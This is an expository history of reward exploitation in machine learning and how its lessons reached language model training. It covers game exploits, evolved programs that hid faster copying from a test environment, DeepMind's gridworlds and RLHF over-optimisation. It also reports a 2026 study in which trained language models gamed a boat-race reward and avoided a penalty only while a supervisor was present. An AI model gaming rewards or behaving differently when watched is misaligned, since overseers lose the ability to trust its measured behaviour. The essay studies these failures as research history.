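# How divisions between machine learning communities slowed the spread of reward exploitation lessons to language models

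## Reward exploitation, research communities and how to recognise a late transfer

Reward exploitation occurs when a machine learning system raises the score its designers measure by behaving in ways they did not want. Researchers recorded versions of it in game-playing programs, simulated evolution, robotics, recommender systems, text generation and automatic software repair. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, later reported the same kinds of failure. The historical question is whether the earlier lessons reached these developers late and, where they did, how much of the delay came from divisions between research communities, meaning groups of researchers who share venues, benchmarks, vocabulary and the literature they cite. Other causes are possible, and in some cases there may have been no delay.

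### Policies, rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains its parts using a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature, and the action is turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and the policy is the rule that picks an action for each temperature. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards choices that brought more reward, until it reaches a sensible rule, such as turning the heater on below 70°F. The designer writes only the reward, and the algorithm searches for a rule that scores well on it.

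The reward is usually a proxy, a measurable score used in training in place of what people really want. The owner of the thermostat wants a comfortable room, but the program can only compute a number from a sensor. Designers use proxy rewards because the real goal is too vague, too slow or too expensive to measure at every training step.

Suppose an installer hangs the sensor just above the radiator, and the reward is the number of hourly readings within range over a day. Policy A heats the room properly. The room is comfortable for 20 of the 24 hours, but the sensor runs hot while the radiator is on and reads within range for only 18. Policy B fires the heater in short bursts that warm the sensor and little else, so the sensor reads within range for all 24 hours while the room is comfortable for only 3. B scores higher on the proxy, although A is much better by the owner's standard. Because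 the reward depends only on the sensor, more training moves the thermostat from A towards B. If the thermostat did badly on both measures, it would be poorly trained rather than exploiting the reward.

The flaw can lie in the training environment rather than the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, separates cases where a system satisfies the training signal without solving the task from cases where it breaks the intended limits of its training environment. The misplaced sensor is an example of the first kind of reward exploitation. A simulated thermostat that learned to get heat from nothing by triggering a bug in the simulator would be an example of the second.

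### A formal definition and a dispute over the term

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

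J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

One of the thermostat policies A and B has a higher proxy reward, J₁, but a lower true reward, J₂, than the other. If no two policies differ in this way, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Under the definition, a small change can unexpectedly make a safe proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, it becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values those two at 2. If the attic is instead worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts all three equally is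 safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Their main theorem shows that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives no guidance for learning. Finite sets of policies always allow some useful unhackable pairs. The definition is deliberately strict. A proxy is hackable if a change in policy could ever raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even if training never makes that change. Almost every practical proxy is hackable in this sense, so dating a failure requires a record of what happened as well as the theorem.

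The meaning of "reward hacking" is also disputed. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, separates two meanings. One is the exploitation of a misspecified reward, in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. The other is "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task set in a prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests its code should pass. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A model that learns to flatter because its training reward favours flattery has exploited the reward without cheating on any stated task. A model can also learn to cheat from training on documents about reward hacking, without a faulty reward.

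METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses "reward hacking" for any cheating on tasks, but it adds in a footnote quoted under the post that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR sees the cheating as evidence of what the model learned in training. The post's author replies that this is one plausible cause among several. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction, using "reward hacking" for training and "specification gaming" for a model in use. The narrow meaning is awkward because the same behaviour on the same test counts as reward hacking only if someone trained the model on the score. It is still the right meaning for a history of training failures, because a chat assistant's deletion of a failing test shows that something went wrong but doesn't show, without evidence about its training, that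 the deletion was rewarded.

### Two ways to train a language model with rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and mostly takes one of two forms.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies a reward where nobody can write one down. In Lambert's account it has three steps. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. They then collect human judgements on pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally the language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model gives each answer a number, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model is now the policy, and a whole answer is one action.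 Since the reward model is only an estimate, training against it for too long brings over-optimisation: the score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(current policy ‖ starting policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart and β sets the price of drifting.

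In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The checker extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it is 77, otherwise 0. For code, the checker runs unit tests, which compare a program's output with known correct values. A function for Fibonacci numbers, for example, is rewarded if it returns the right values for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Lambert and co-workers coined the name in autumn 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model in January 2025. According to Lambert, early attempts to train language models on the correctness of their answers date from 2022.

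Researchers disagree about how well verifiable rewards resist exploitation. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimisation in domains with such rewards, and reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty, partly because the reward had become harder to over-optimise. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that verifiable signals are narrow, because a checker that looks only at the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. Lambert's own Fibonacci example supports their argument. A function that only stores the three tested values, 0, 1 and 55, passes every test and earns the full reward. A checker avoids the errors of a learned judge, but its tests may still not cover the whole task.

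### The communities

Seven communities matter to the history. Each has its own typical score and its own places to publish.

| Community | Typical score | Main venues |
|---|---|---|
| Game and general reinforcement learning | Game points, hand-written rewards | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR |
| Evolutionary computation | Fitness functions | GECCO, IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation, the journal *Artificial Life* |
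| Robotics | Rewards computed in a simulator | ICRA, IROS, RSS, CoRL |
| Recommender systems | Clicks, viewing time, ratings | RecSys, SIGIR, KDD |
| Text generation | Automatic measures of text quality | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL |
| Program repair | Test suites | ICSE, FSE, ASE, ISSTA |
| AI safety | Any of these, as an object of study | Preprints, workshops, company reports, the Alignment Forum |

Language model researchers publish mostly at the general machine learning conferences in the first row and the text conferences in the fifth. They have much less reason to attend a software engineering conference such as ICSE or an evolutionary computation conference such as GECCO. If community boundaries slow the spread of lessons, then lessons from program repair and simulated evolution should have reached these researchers less readily than lessons from game playing. The communities do overlap, though,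 because people change fields and much AI safety work appears at the general conferences.

### Four dates and two questions

A late transfer is a case where a usable, written lesson existed in one community and another community met the same failure without using it. Four dates help to establish one:

1. **The first written record** of the failure in its original field. The record has to be something an outsider could have found and applied, and this is harder to pin down than it sounds. According to Dharna and colleagues, accounts of surprising behaviour mostly circulate as informal anecdotes among researchers, and 16 of their 26 had no earlier formal write-up. Skalse and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed work devoted specifically to reward hacking before 2022, although individual examples were decades old.
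2. **The first known occurrence in language model training.** "Known" matters, because companies do not publish every failed run. The true date may be earlier.
3. **The first analysis in a language model paper**, meaning one that measures the failure or explains it. A passing complaint about odd outputs is not enough.
4. **General use of a remedy**, the point at which published training recipes include it as a matter of course. This is the softest of the four dates. Remedies also go out of fashion again, as the KL penalty did in some reasoning models.

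A lesson reached language models late only if knowledge of the older work would have shortened the time between the failure becoming possible in them and the remedy becoming standard. Suppose a robotics paper describes a failure in 2005, a language model first shows it in 2019, an analysis follows in 2020 and the remedy is standard by 2021. The full gap of sixteen years is the least informative measure, because for fourteen of those years no language model was training on a reward of that kind and nobody could have used the lesson. That leaves a delay of two years at most, and testing the remedy would have taken some of that time even if researchers had known about the earlier paper.

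The next questions are whether the later work cited the earlier work and whether the earlier remedy would have worked on the new problem. A game designer who notices that players can score by driving in circles can rewrite the scoring rule, but a reward model with billions of parameters has no such rule to rewrite. In that case, researchers in the older field could have warned about the problem but not supplied a fix, and the warning alone might have saved months of work or no time at all.

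### What a reference list can show

A reference list is the best evidence of contact between fields that an outsider can check. It shows that at least one author knew the earlier work existed by the date of publication, but little more.

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors from many academic fields about 17,154 references in their own papers. Respondents said 54% of the references had minor or very minor influence on their research choices. They had found about 58% of the references before the project began or in its early stages, and the rest once the work was well under way, some as late as peer review. Highly cited works were more likely to have been influential. The predicted chance that a reference had major influence was 6.2% for a work with one citation and 20.6% for a work with 10,000. A single citation of an obscure paper from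 another field, in a section on related work, is therefore weak evidence that the paper's lesson shaped the research, though the survey did not look specifically at citations between fields.

Some citing authors may not have opened the paper. *Read before you cite!*, by Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, tracks misprints in references. When many papers repeat the same wrong page number, most of their authors presumably copied the reference from one another. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate from the frequency of such repeats that only about 20% of citers read the original. This figure is less reliable than the survey's, because the method works only for famous papers and someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper.

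Besides citing work they did not use, authors can leave out work that influenced them, so a missing citation does not prove they were unaware of it. *Problems of citation analysis* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 2010) studied articles in biogeography and found that most of the influence on them went uncited. Machine learning is a very different field, but the same could plausibly happen there, because authors leave out what they take to be common knowledge and carry habits between fields without citing a source. Lambert, who wrote the textbook on RLHF, trained as a roboticist. An author with that background could draw on years of experience with flawed simulators in a language model paper and cite none of it.

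The text around a reference is often more informative than the reference itself. Skalse and colleagues open with an electronic circuit, evolved by a computer program and reported in 2002, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The citation shows that the story had passed from evolutionary computation to a general machine learning conference by 2022, but not that the circuit influenced their definition of reward hacking, which rests on the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The evidence of transfer is much stronger when a paper names an older method and bases its remedy on it. A single missing reference is only weak evidence that a lesson had not spread, but when a series of papers all present as new a failure long documented elsewhere, their authors probably did not know about the earlier work.

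## Exploits in games and simulated evolution, and how they were recorded

### CoastRunners and two warnings from 2016

CoastRunners is a computer game in which players race motorboats around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes training a reinforcement learning agent on the game. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

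The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timed so that it hit all three just as they came back. While doing so, it repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and drove against the direction of the race. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. The post establishes that the failure happened, but it has limited value as an experiment because it does not name the learning algorithm or say how many runs showed the behaviour.

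DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later offered an explanation. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. Shaping means paying an agent for steps towards a goal, because a reward that arrives only at the finish is hard to learn from. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had published a safe way to do this in 1999. The designer gives each position s a value Φ(s) that rises towards the finish, and a move from s to s′ earns

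F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a boat that circles back to its starting point earns nothing from shaping, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The CoastRunners targets paid for the way out and charged nothing for the way back. The theory behind a remedy was therefore seventeen years old, and it came from reinforcement learning itself. No boundary between fields kept it from OpenAI. A more likely obstacle is that the score came ready-made with the game, so nobody had sat down to design a shaping reward.

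Amodei, who co-wrote the post, already knew about the general problem. Six months earlier he had been the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a survey that many safety researchers still cite. It lists reward hacking among five research problems and draws on evidence from several fields, including the evolved circuit that turned into a radio and an advertising system that makes popular advertisements more popular by showing them in larger type. The survey argues that such cases have general causes, such as goals that an agent can observe only in part, and are not just mistakes by individual designers. So by June 2016 a machine learning paper had already brought together lessons from evolutionary computation and online advertising. The survey may have helped OpenAI recognise what the boat was doing, but it did not stop the company from trusting the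 score.

The December post also suggests three ways to avoid a faulty score: imitating human players, adding human feedback, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It cautions that if a neural network infers the reward, the result could contain "unnatural" regions of high reward, meaning situations that the network scores highly although they match no sensible goal. The survey had given a similar warning in June about learned rewards with "pathologically high values" along some dimension. The danger arises because a network's scores are most reliable near the examples it learned from, while training moves a policy towards whatever scores highest, including situations that the network scores far too highly.

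This is a fair description of the over-optimisation that researchers later measured in RLHF reward models, although neither text reports an experiment on it and the post was about racing games. Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both co-wrote the survey, later co-wrote the 2017 paper that trained agents on human preferences. At least some of the people who developed learned rewards had therefore described the method's main weakness beforehand.

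### What evolutionary computation left unpublished

Researchers in evolutionary computation had encountered the problem much earlier. Their programs keep a population of candidate designs, copy the better ones with small random changes, and repeat. A fitness function scores each candidate and serves as the reward. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked the field's mailing lists for stories of surprising results. They received 90 submissions, published 32 anecdotes, and made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author. One group of anecdotes, including several from program repair, concerns misspecified fitness functions. Another concerns bugs in simulators.

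Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures, built from blocks, that could jump. The first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. It produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes a tall tower that stood still, since a tower's centre of gravity is already high. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Some scores rose almost tenfold, which looked like a great success until Krcah watched the creatures. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole. At the start they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot high into the air without ever jumping. Karl Sims had run into a similar problem in 1994, when creatures selected for speed over the ground grew tall and fell over.

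To study how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates, Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared, so the test failed to detect the faster mutants.

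Ofria next gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. That helped, but the programs evolved to use their speed-raising abilities only some of the time. A program that used them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then outbreed its rivals. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing any running program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

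Ofria's experiments were part of research published in 2001. Sixteen years later, in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) discussed agents that behave well only while a supervisor is present. They wrote that the technical literature had not yet investigated this problem for reinforcement learning agents, and they used diesel cars that detected emissions tests as a real example. Ofria's experiments had already provided an example in software, including one fix that failed and one that worked, but the account did not circulate widely until Lehman and colleagues published it in 2018, so the DeepMind researchers could hardly have used it. Knowledge was lost in this case, though it was not strictly a late transfer.

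According to Lehman and colleagues, nobody had written up these exploits partly because researchers saw them as obstacles. They fixed the bug, changed the experiment, or reduced the surprise to a single data point. Surprise is also subjective, which doesn't suit scientific prose, and the odd result usually had little to do with the question under study. Reviewers expect a paper to report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. Researchers instead passed the stories on as "oral tradition", in laboratories and as comic relief in talks, so outsiders had little to read about a pattern that experienced people in the field knew well.

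The account is plausible, but it comes from people who volunteered their best stories, so it cannot show how often such failures occurred. One exception to it is a 1999 paper by Marc Schoenauer and co-workers, *Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers*. They had tried to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard geological measure as the fitness function. Evolution produced layouts with very high scores that an expert dismissed as chaotic piles of rock. They put the general lesson in the paper's title, seventeen years before CoastRunners.

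Reinforcement learning researchers had their own reason for not reporting exploits. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms wants to know which algorithm can raise the score. For that purpose an exploit is a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to raise the score, so the researcher sees no failure to report.

### A joke paper, a public list and a test suite

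One early record appeared at SIGBOVIK, a yearly 1 April event that features spoof research, according to Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros*. Murphy (2013) nevertheless says in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* that "This work is 100% real." Murphy's program used a short recording of a person playing a Nintendo game to find values in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory that tended to rise, such as the score or the level number. It then treated higher values as winning and searched ahead for button presses that raised them.

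The program played Tetris badly. It stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line, probably because placing a piece earns a few points at once. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused. In Bubble Bobble it paused for about a thousand frames, roughly 17 seconds, until a promising continuation came up. Murphy guessed that a paused game still looked like modest progress because some memory values, such as the position in the music, kept rising. The program used search rather than reinforcement learning, but its objective came from human behaviour, and the search exploited a flaw in that objective three years before OpenAI's post warned about inferred rewards.

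Although the paper appeared in a joke venue, Yirka (2013), in *Programmer creates lexicographic ordering code to play early Nintendo games*, reported it to a general readership within two weeks. But the paper had no label that would lead a researcher to it by subject. Its title and keywords concern Mario and memory inspection, and the Tetris pause takes up a few lines near the end. Neither the gridworlds paper nor the 2026 study that rebuilt the gridworlds environments for language models cites the Mario paper.

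Lists solved part of this problem. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the gridworlds, published *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post introducing a public master list of such cases. It drew on several earlier lists, including one by the writer Gwern Branwen, whose website also hosts a copy of Murphy's paper, and on the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Anyone could submit a case through a form. The list began with 30 examples and had about 60 by April 2020, when the DeepMind post appeared. Its length matters because people who hear about one exploit tend to reply that the designer should simply close the loophole, and that reply is much less convincing after fifty examples.

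The list and the DeepMind post gave the phenomenon a name, a definition and a single source to cite. Skalse and colleagues cite the post in their formal work on reward hacking. But relying on these summaries obscures the original records, and details can change in the retelling. For example, DeepMind wrote that the CoastRunners agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting blocks, whereas OpenAI wrote that the points were part of the game and the mistake was to adopt them without checking.

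Leike and colleagues used another form of record, a set of small environments that other researchers could download and run. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent receives an ordinary reward, while a second function, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want. One environment is a miniature copy of CoastRunners, for which the paper cites OpenAI's post. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point for each step. If it steps on and off the same tile, it gains a net 1 point every two steps, or 50 over an episode of 100 steps. Going around the track properly earns the same reward, but the hidden function counts only clockwise progress.

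In another environment, the agent earns points for tomato plants that look watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. Both algorithms moved back and forth in the boat race and used the bucket. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm had a way to learn the hidden function. They concede that the tests may seem unfair to the agent, but reply that real designers also write incomplete reward functions.

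A runnable test has an advantage over an anecdote because later researchers can try new methods on it. *Parenting* (2019), which proposes training from the choices of a human "parent", uses tasks that closely match the gridworlds, including a bucket that makes a whole garden look watered. The suite also appears in general guides to the field. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes it alongside *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which it calls a "landmark paper".

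### The gridworlds rebuilt for language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) brought the boat race to language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They wanted a way to produce the failure on demand with few resources, because most known cases had been found after the fact in large commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. They presented each grid as text. The prompt identified the model's symbol and its four possible moves, but gave no information about the goal, the reward or safety. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps.

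Çağatan and Zhao first tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before it acts, without training them on the environments. They then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts from the same starting point (in this study four) and makes the better ones more likely. The table gives results for the boat race and the absent supervisor environment. In the absent supervisor environment, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile where 30 points are deducted if a supervisor is present. The hidden function deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there.

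| Model | Boat race: reward | Boat race: hidden score | Absent supervisor: reward | Absent supervisor: hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, untrained on the task | 9.4 | 12.7 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained on the task | 24.1 | 48.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | −24.2 | −23.1 | −50.0 | −56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | about 22 | near 0 | about 25 (two of three runs) | about 10 (two of three runs) |
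| Qwen2.5-14B before training | −35.2 | −28.7 | −62.5 | −62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | about 22 | near 0 | about 40 | about 25 |

The trained models provide the better evidence. They earned a reward of 22 in the boat race by stepping back and forth on one tile, which is close to the maximum because no strategy can earn much more than 25 in 50 steps. They did nothing similar before training. Çağatan and Zhao also count the untrained GPT-5-mini as gaming the task because it fell into a two-cell loop. But the prompt never showed it the reward, and its loop earned far less than the honest laps of Qwen3-235B-Thinking. By the standard of the thermostat example, it was playing badly rather than exploiting the reward. Some of the weak results also came from models not knowing the task. When the prompt told the other Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still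 well below what the reasoning version scored without being told.

In the absent supervisor environment, the goal is worth 50 points and, in the original design, the supervisor is present in half the episodes. A model that always took the short cut across the tile would average a reward of at most 35. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged about 40, so it must often have avoided the tile when the supervisor was there. The gap of about 15 between its reward and its hidden score is what crossing the tile in every unsupervised episode would produce. The figures are approximate and the run had not finished, but they fit a model that avoids the tile only under supervision, much like Ofria's programs.

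Çağatan and Zhao then tried to correct the behaviour by standard means:

- **Larger models.** The boat race exploit persisted from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.
- **Finer credit for individual steps.** A variant called GiGPO compares different actions taken from the same position. It made no difference in the two environments where they tried it.
- **Prompts that encourage exploration.** These delayed the short cut in the absent supervisor environment but did not prevent it.
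- **A longer memory.** Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help.
- **A bonus for randomness.** A small bonus changed nothing in the environments where the models were failing, and one ten times larger reduced the output to nonsense.

Every run also included a small KL penalty. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models explore too little. The models are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, and they settle on it before finding the safe policy.

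That explanation fits a third environment, where the reward and the hidden score are the same. There the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode and so avoids the penalty for each further step, and one 14-billion-parameter run found the real goal. The explanation is less convincing for the boat race, where laps earn no more reward than dithering, so a model that had tried both would have no reason to prefer laps. With the absent supervisor, more exploration could at best teach a model to avoid the tile while someone is watching. All the remedies on the list help a model to search for reward or learn from it, but in these two environments the reward itself is at fault. Leike and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that a faulty reward gives an agent no incentive to correct it. They recommended work on learning the reward from people, an approach the 2026 experiments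 do not test.

The study is a very clear case of transfer between communities, since it names an older method and rebuilds it. Any delay was shorter than the nine years between the two papers, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became widespread in language models only in 2025. The reference list includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the gridworlds paper, the 2020 DeepMind post and the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues. It omits the collection by Lehman and colleagues and OpenAI's post about CoastRunners, although the boat race derives from that post. Çağatan and Zhao cite the DeepMind post as evidence that reward hacking occurs across many environments and algorithms, and that post draws on a list that already included the evolutionary anecdotes. Anyone who followed the link could have learned about the falling creatures without seeing the paper that first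 collected them.

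## Learned reward models, from Atari games to language models

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Instead of writing a reward function, they showed people video clips of the hand's attempts and asked which looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences*. The faulty score came from people misjudging what they saw, whereas in CoastRunners it was built into the game.

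### Fitting a reward to human choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain the method, although the hand appears only in the blog post. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, gives every moment of a clip a number. If the numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the model's prediction is

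P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise choices into scores. With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable, so a choice of the second clip would cause a larger correction than a choice of the first. Only the difference between the totals matters. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

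The method needs few labels. With 700 choices, agents in simulated robot tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 choices, collected in less than an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward function.

A learned reward model may score some unfamiliar behaviour far too highly, as Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016. Suppose an agent could try 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours, all worth 0, and the model's errors on them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring behaviour will typically score above 3. Reinforcement learning tends to find that behaviour and repeat it, which raises the measured reward by about 3 and leaves the true reward at 0.

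The false grasp had a different cause. People preferred it, so a network that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded it. More labels of the same kind can correct errors in a reward model but not in the judgement behind the labels, so the team had to change what people saw.

### Nine Atari games and a frozen reward model

Christiano and colleagues normally kept asking people for new choices as the agent improved, but as a test they also trained agents only on choices gathered at the beginning. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The early clips probably held little information about winning, because an untrained player rarely wins a point. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people must give feedback during reinforcement learning, not just before it. The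 first deep learning paper on the method thus reported both the danger of a fixed reward model and a remedy.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) examined the danger more closely in nine games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest. Random play makes almost no progress in some of them, so each agent first learned to imitate recordings of an expert. The researchers then fitted a reward model to choices between clips of about 1.7 seconds, trained the agent on the model's scores, collected choices about the agent's latest play, and repeated the cycle. Each run lasted 50 million steps and used up to 6,800 choices, 500 of them at the start.

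A program made most of the choices between clips, picking whichever earned more points in the real game score, which the agent never received. This saved human labor and gave the researchers a true reward to compare with the learned one. The agents beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and outperformed humans in Pong and Enduro.

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from its first step, in no game did it do significantly better than agents whose reward model was still changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed. The labels had corrected the reward model only on the play of the agents that produced the clips. A new agent plays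 differently, so it can encounter errors that the labels never corrected.

Continued labelling usually stopped such exploits. Once an agent used a loophole often, clips of it appeared in the comparisons shown to the annotator. The annotator rejected them, and the next update lowered their predicted reward. True performance sometimes dipped while predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only after labelling had stopped.

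The remedy depends on accurate labels, and a program that labels clips using the game score is unusually accurate. When contractors with no background in reinforcement learning chose between clips instead, results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and their choices created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movement. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalized the agent for dying, although dying does not lower the game score.

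The paper cites Lehman and colleagues' collection of evolutionary anecdotes, published earlier the same year, as evidence that agents also exploit hand-written rewards. Once the anecdotes were written down, they reached researchers working on learned rewards within months.

### From Atari to GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The four tasks were to continue a passage of fiction cheerfully, to continue one with vivid physical description, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, so the Bradley-Terry formula has four terms in the denominator instead of two.

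An Atari agent begins with random moves and has nothing to lose, whereas GPT-2 could already write fluently, and training on the reward alone would have produced incoherent text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a modified reward,

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y the output, r the reward model's score, π the policy and ρ the starting model. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is the KL penalty. Suppose the starting model would write a certain summary once in 1,000 attempts and the policy now writes it once in 10. The ratio is 100 and its logarithm about 4.6. At β = 0.1, the value used for news summaries, that summary costs 0.46, so it remains worthwhile only if its score exceeds that of ordinary summaries by more.

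The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. It also preserves variety and, in the fiction tasks, keeps the continuation coherent and on topic. However, it penalizes real improvements and exploited errors alike. A programming mistake that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty showed how limited this protection is. The model sought the lowest human ratings while still staying close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers slept, the model soon began to write only that, in fluent English.

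Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to two papers by Natasha Jaques and co-workers. In the first, from 2017, Jaques's team fine-tuned sequence generators with rewards based on music theory. In the second, from 2019, they trained dialogue systems on implicit signs of human preference, using batch reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. The most widely used method of limiting over-optimisation in language models thus came from work on generating music and dialogue. The 2019 paper had appeared only months before OpenAI cited it.

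Ziegler and colleagues also compared fixed and refreshed reward models. In offline runs, labellers judged only the starting model's outputs. In online runs, they kept judging the current policy's outputs, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Online training made no difference on the fiction tasks, but it did on summaries. The paper's introduction puts the preference for the online policy on TL;DR at 71 percent, but the detailed results give 64 percent, and 65 percent for news. The offline model's summaries were often inaccurate. These figures compare single training runs, and the researchers warn that runs vary considerably, so the advantage is less certain than it appears from the percentages.

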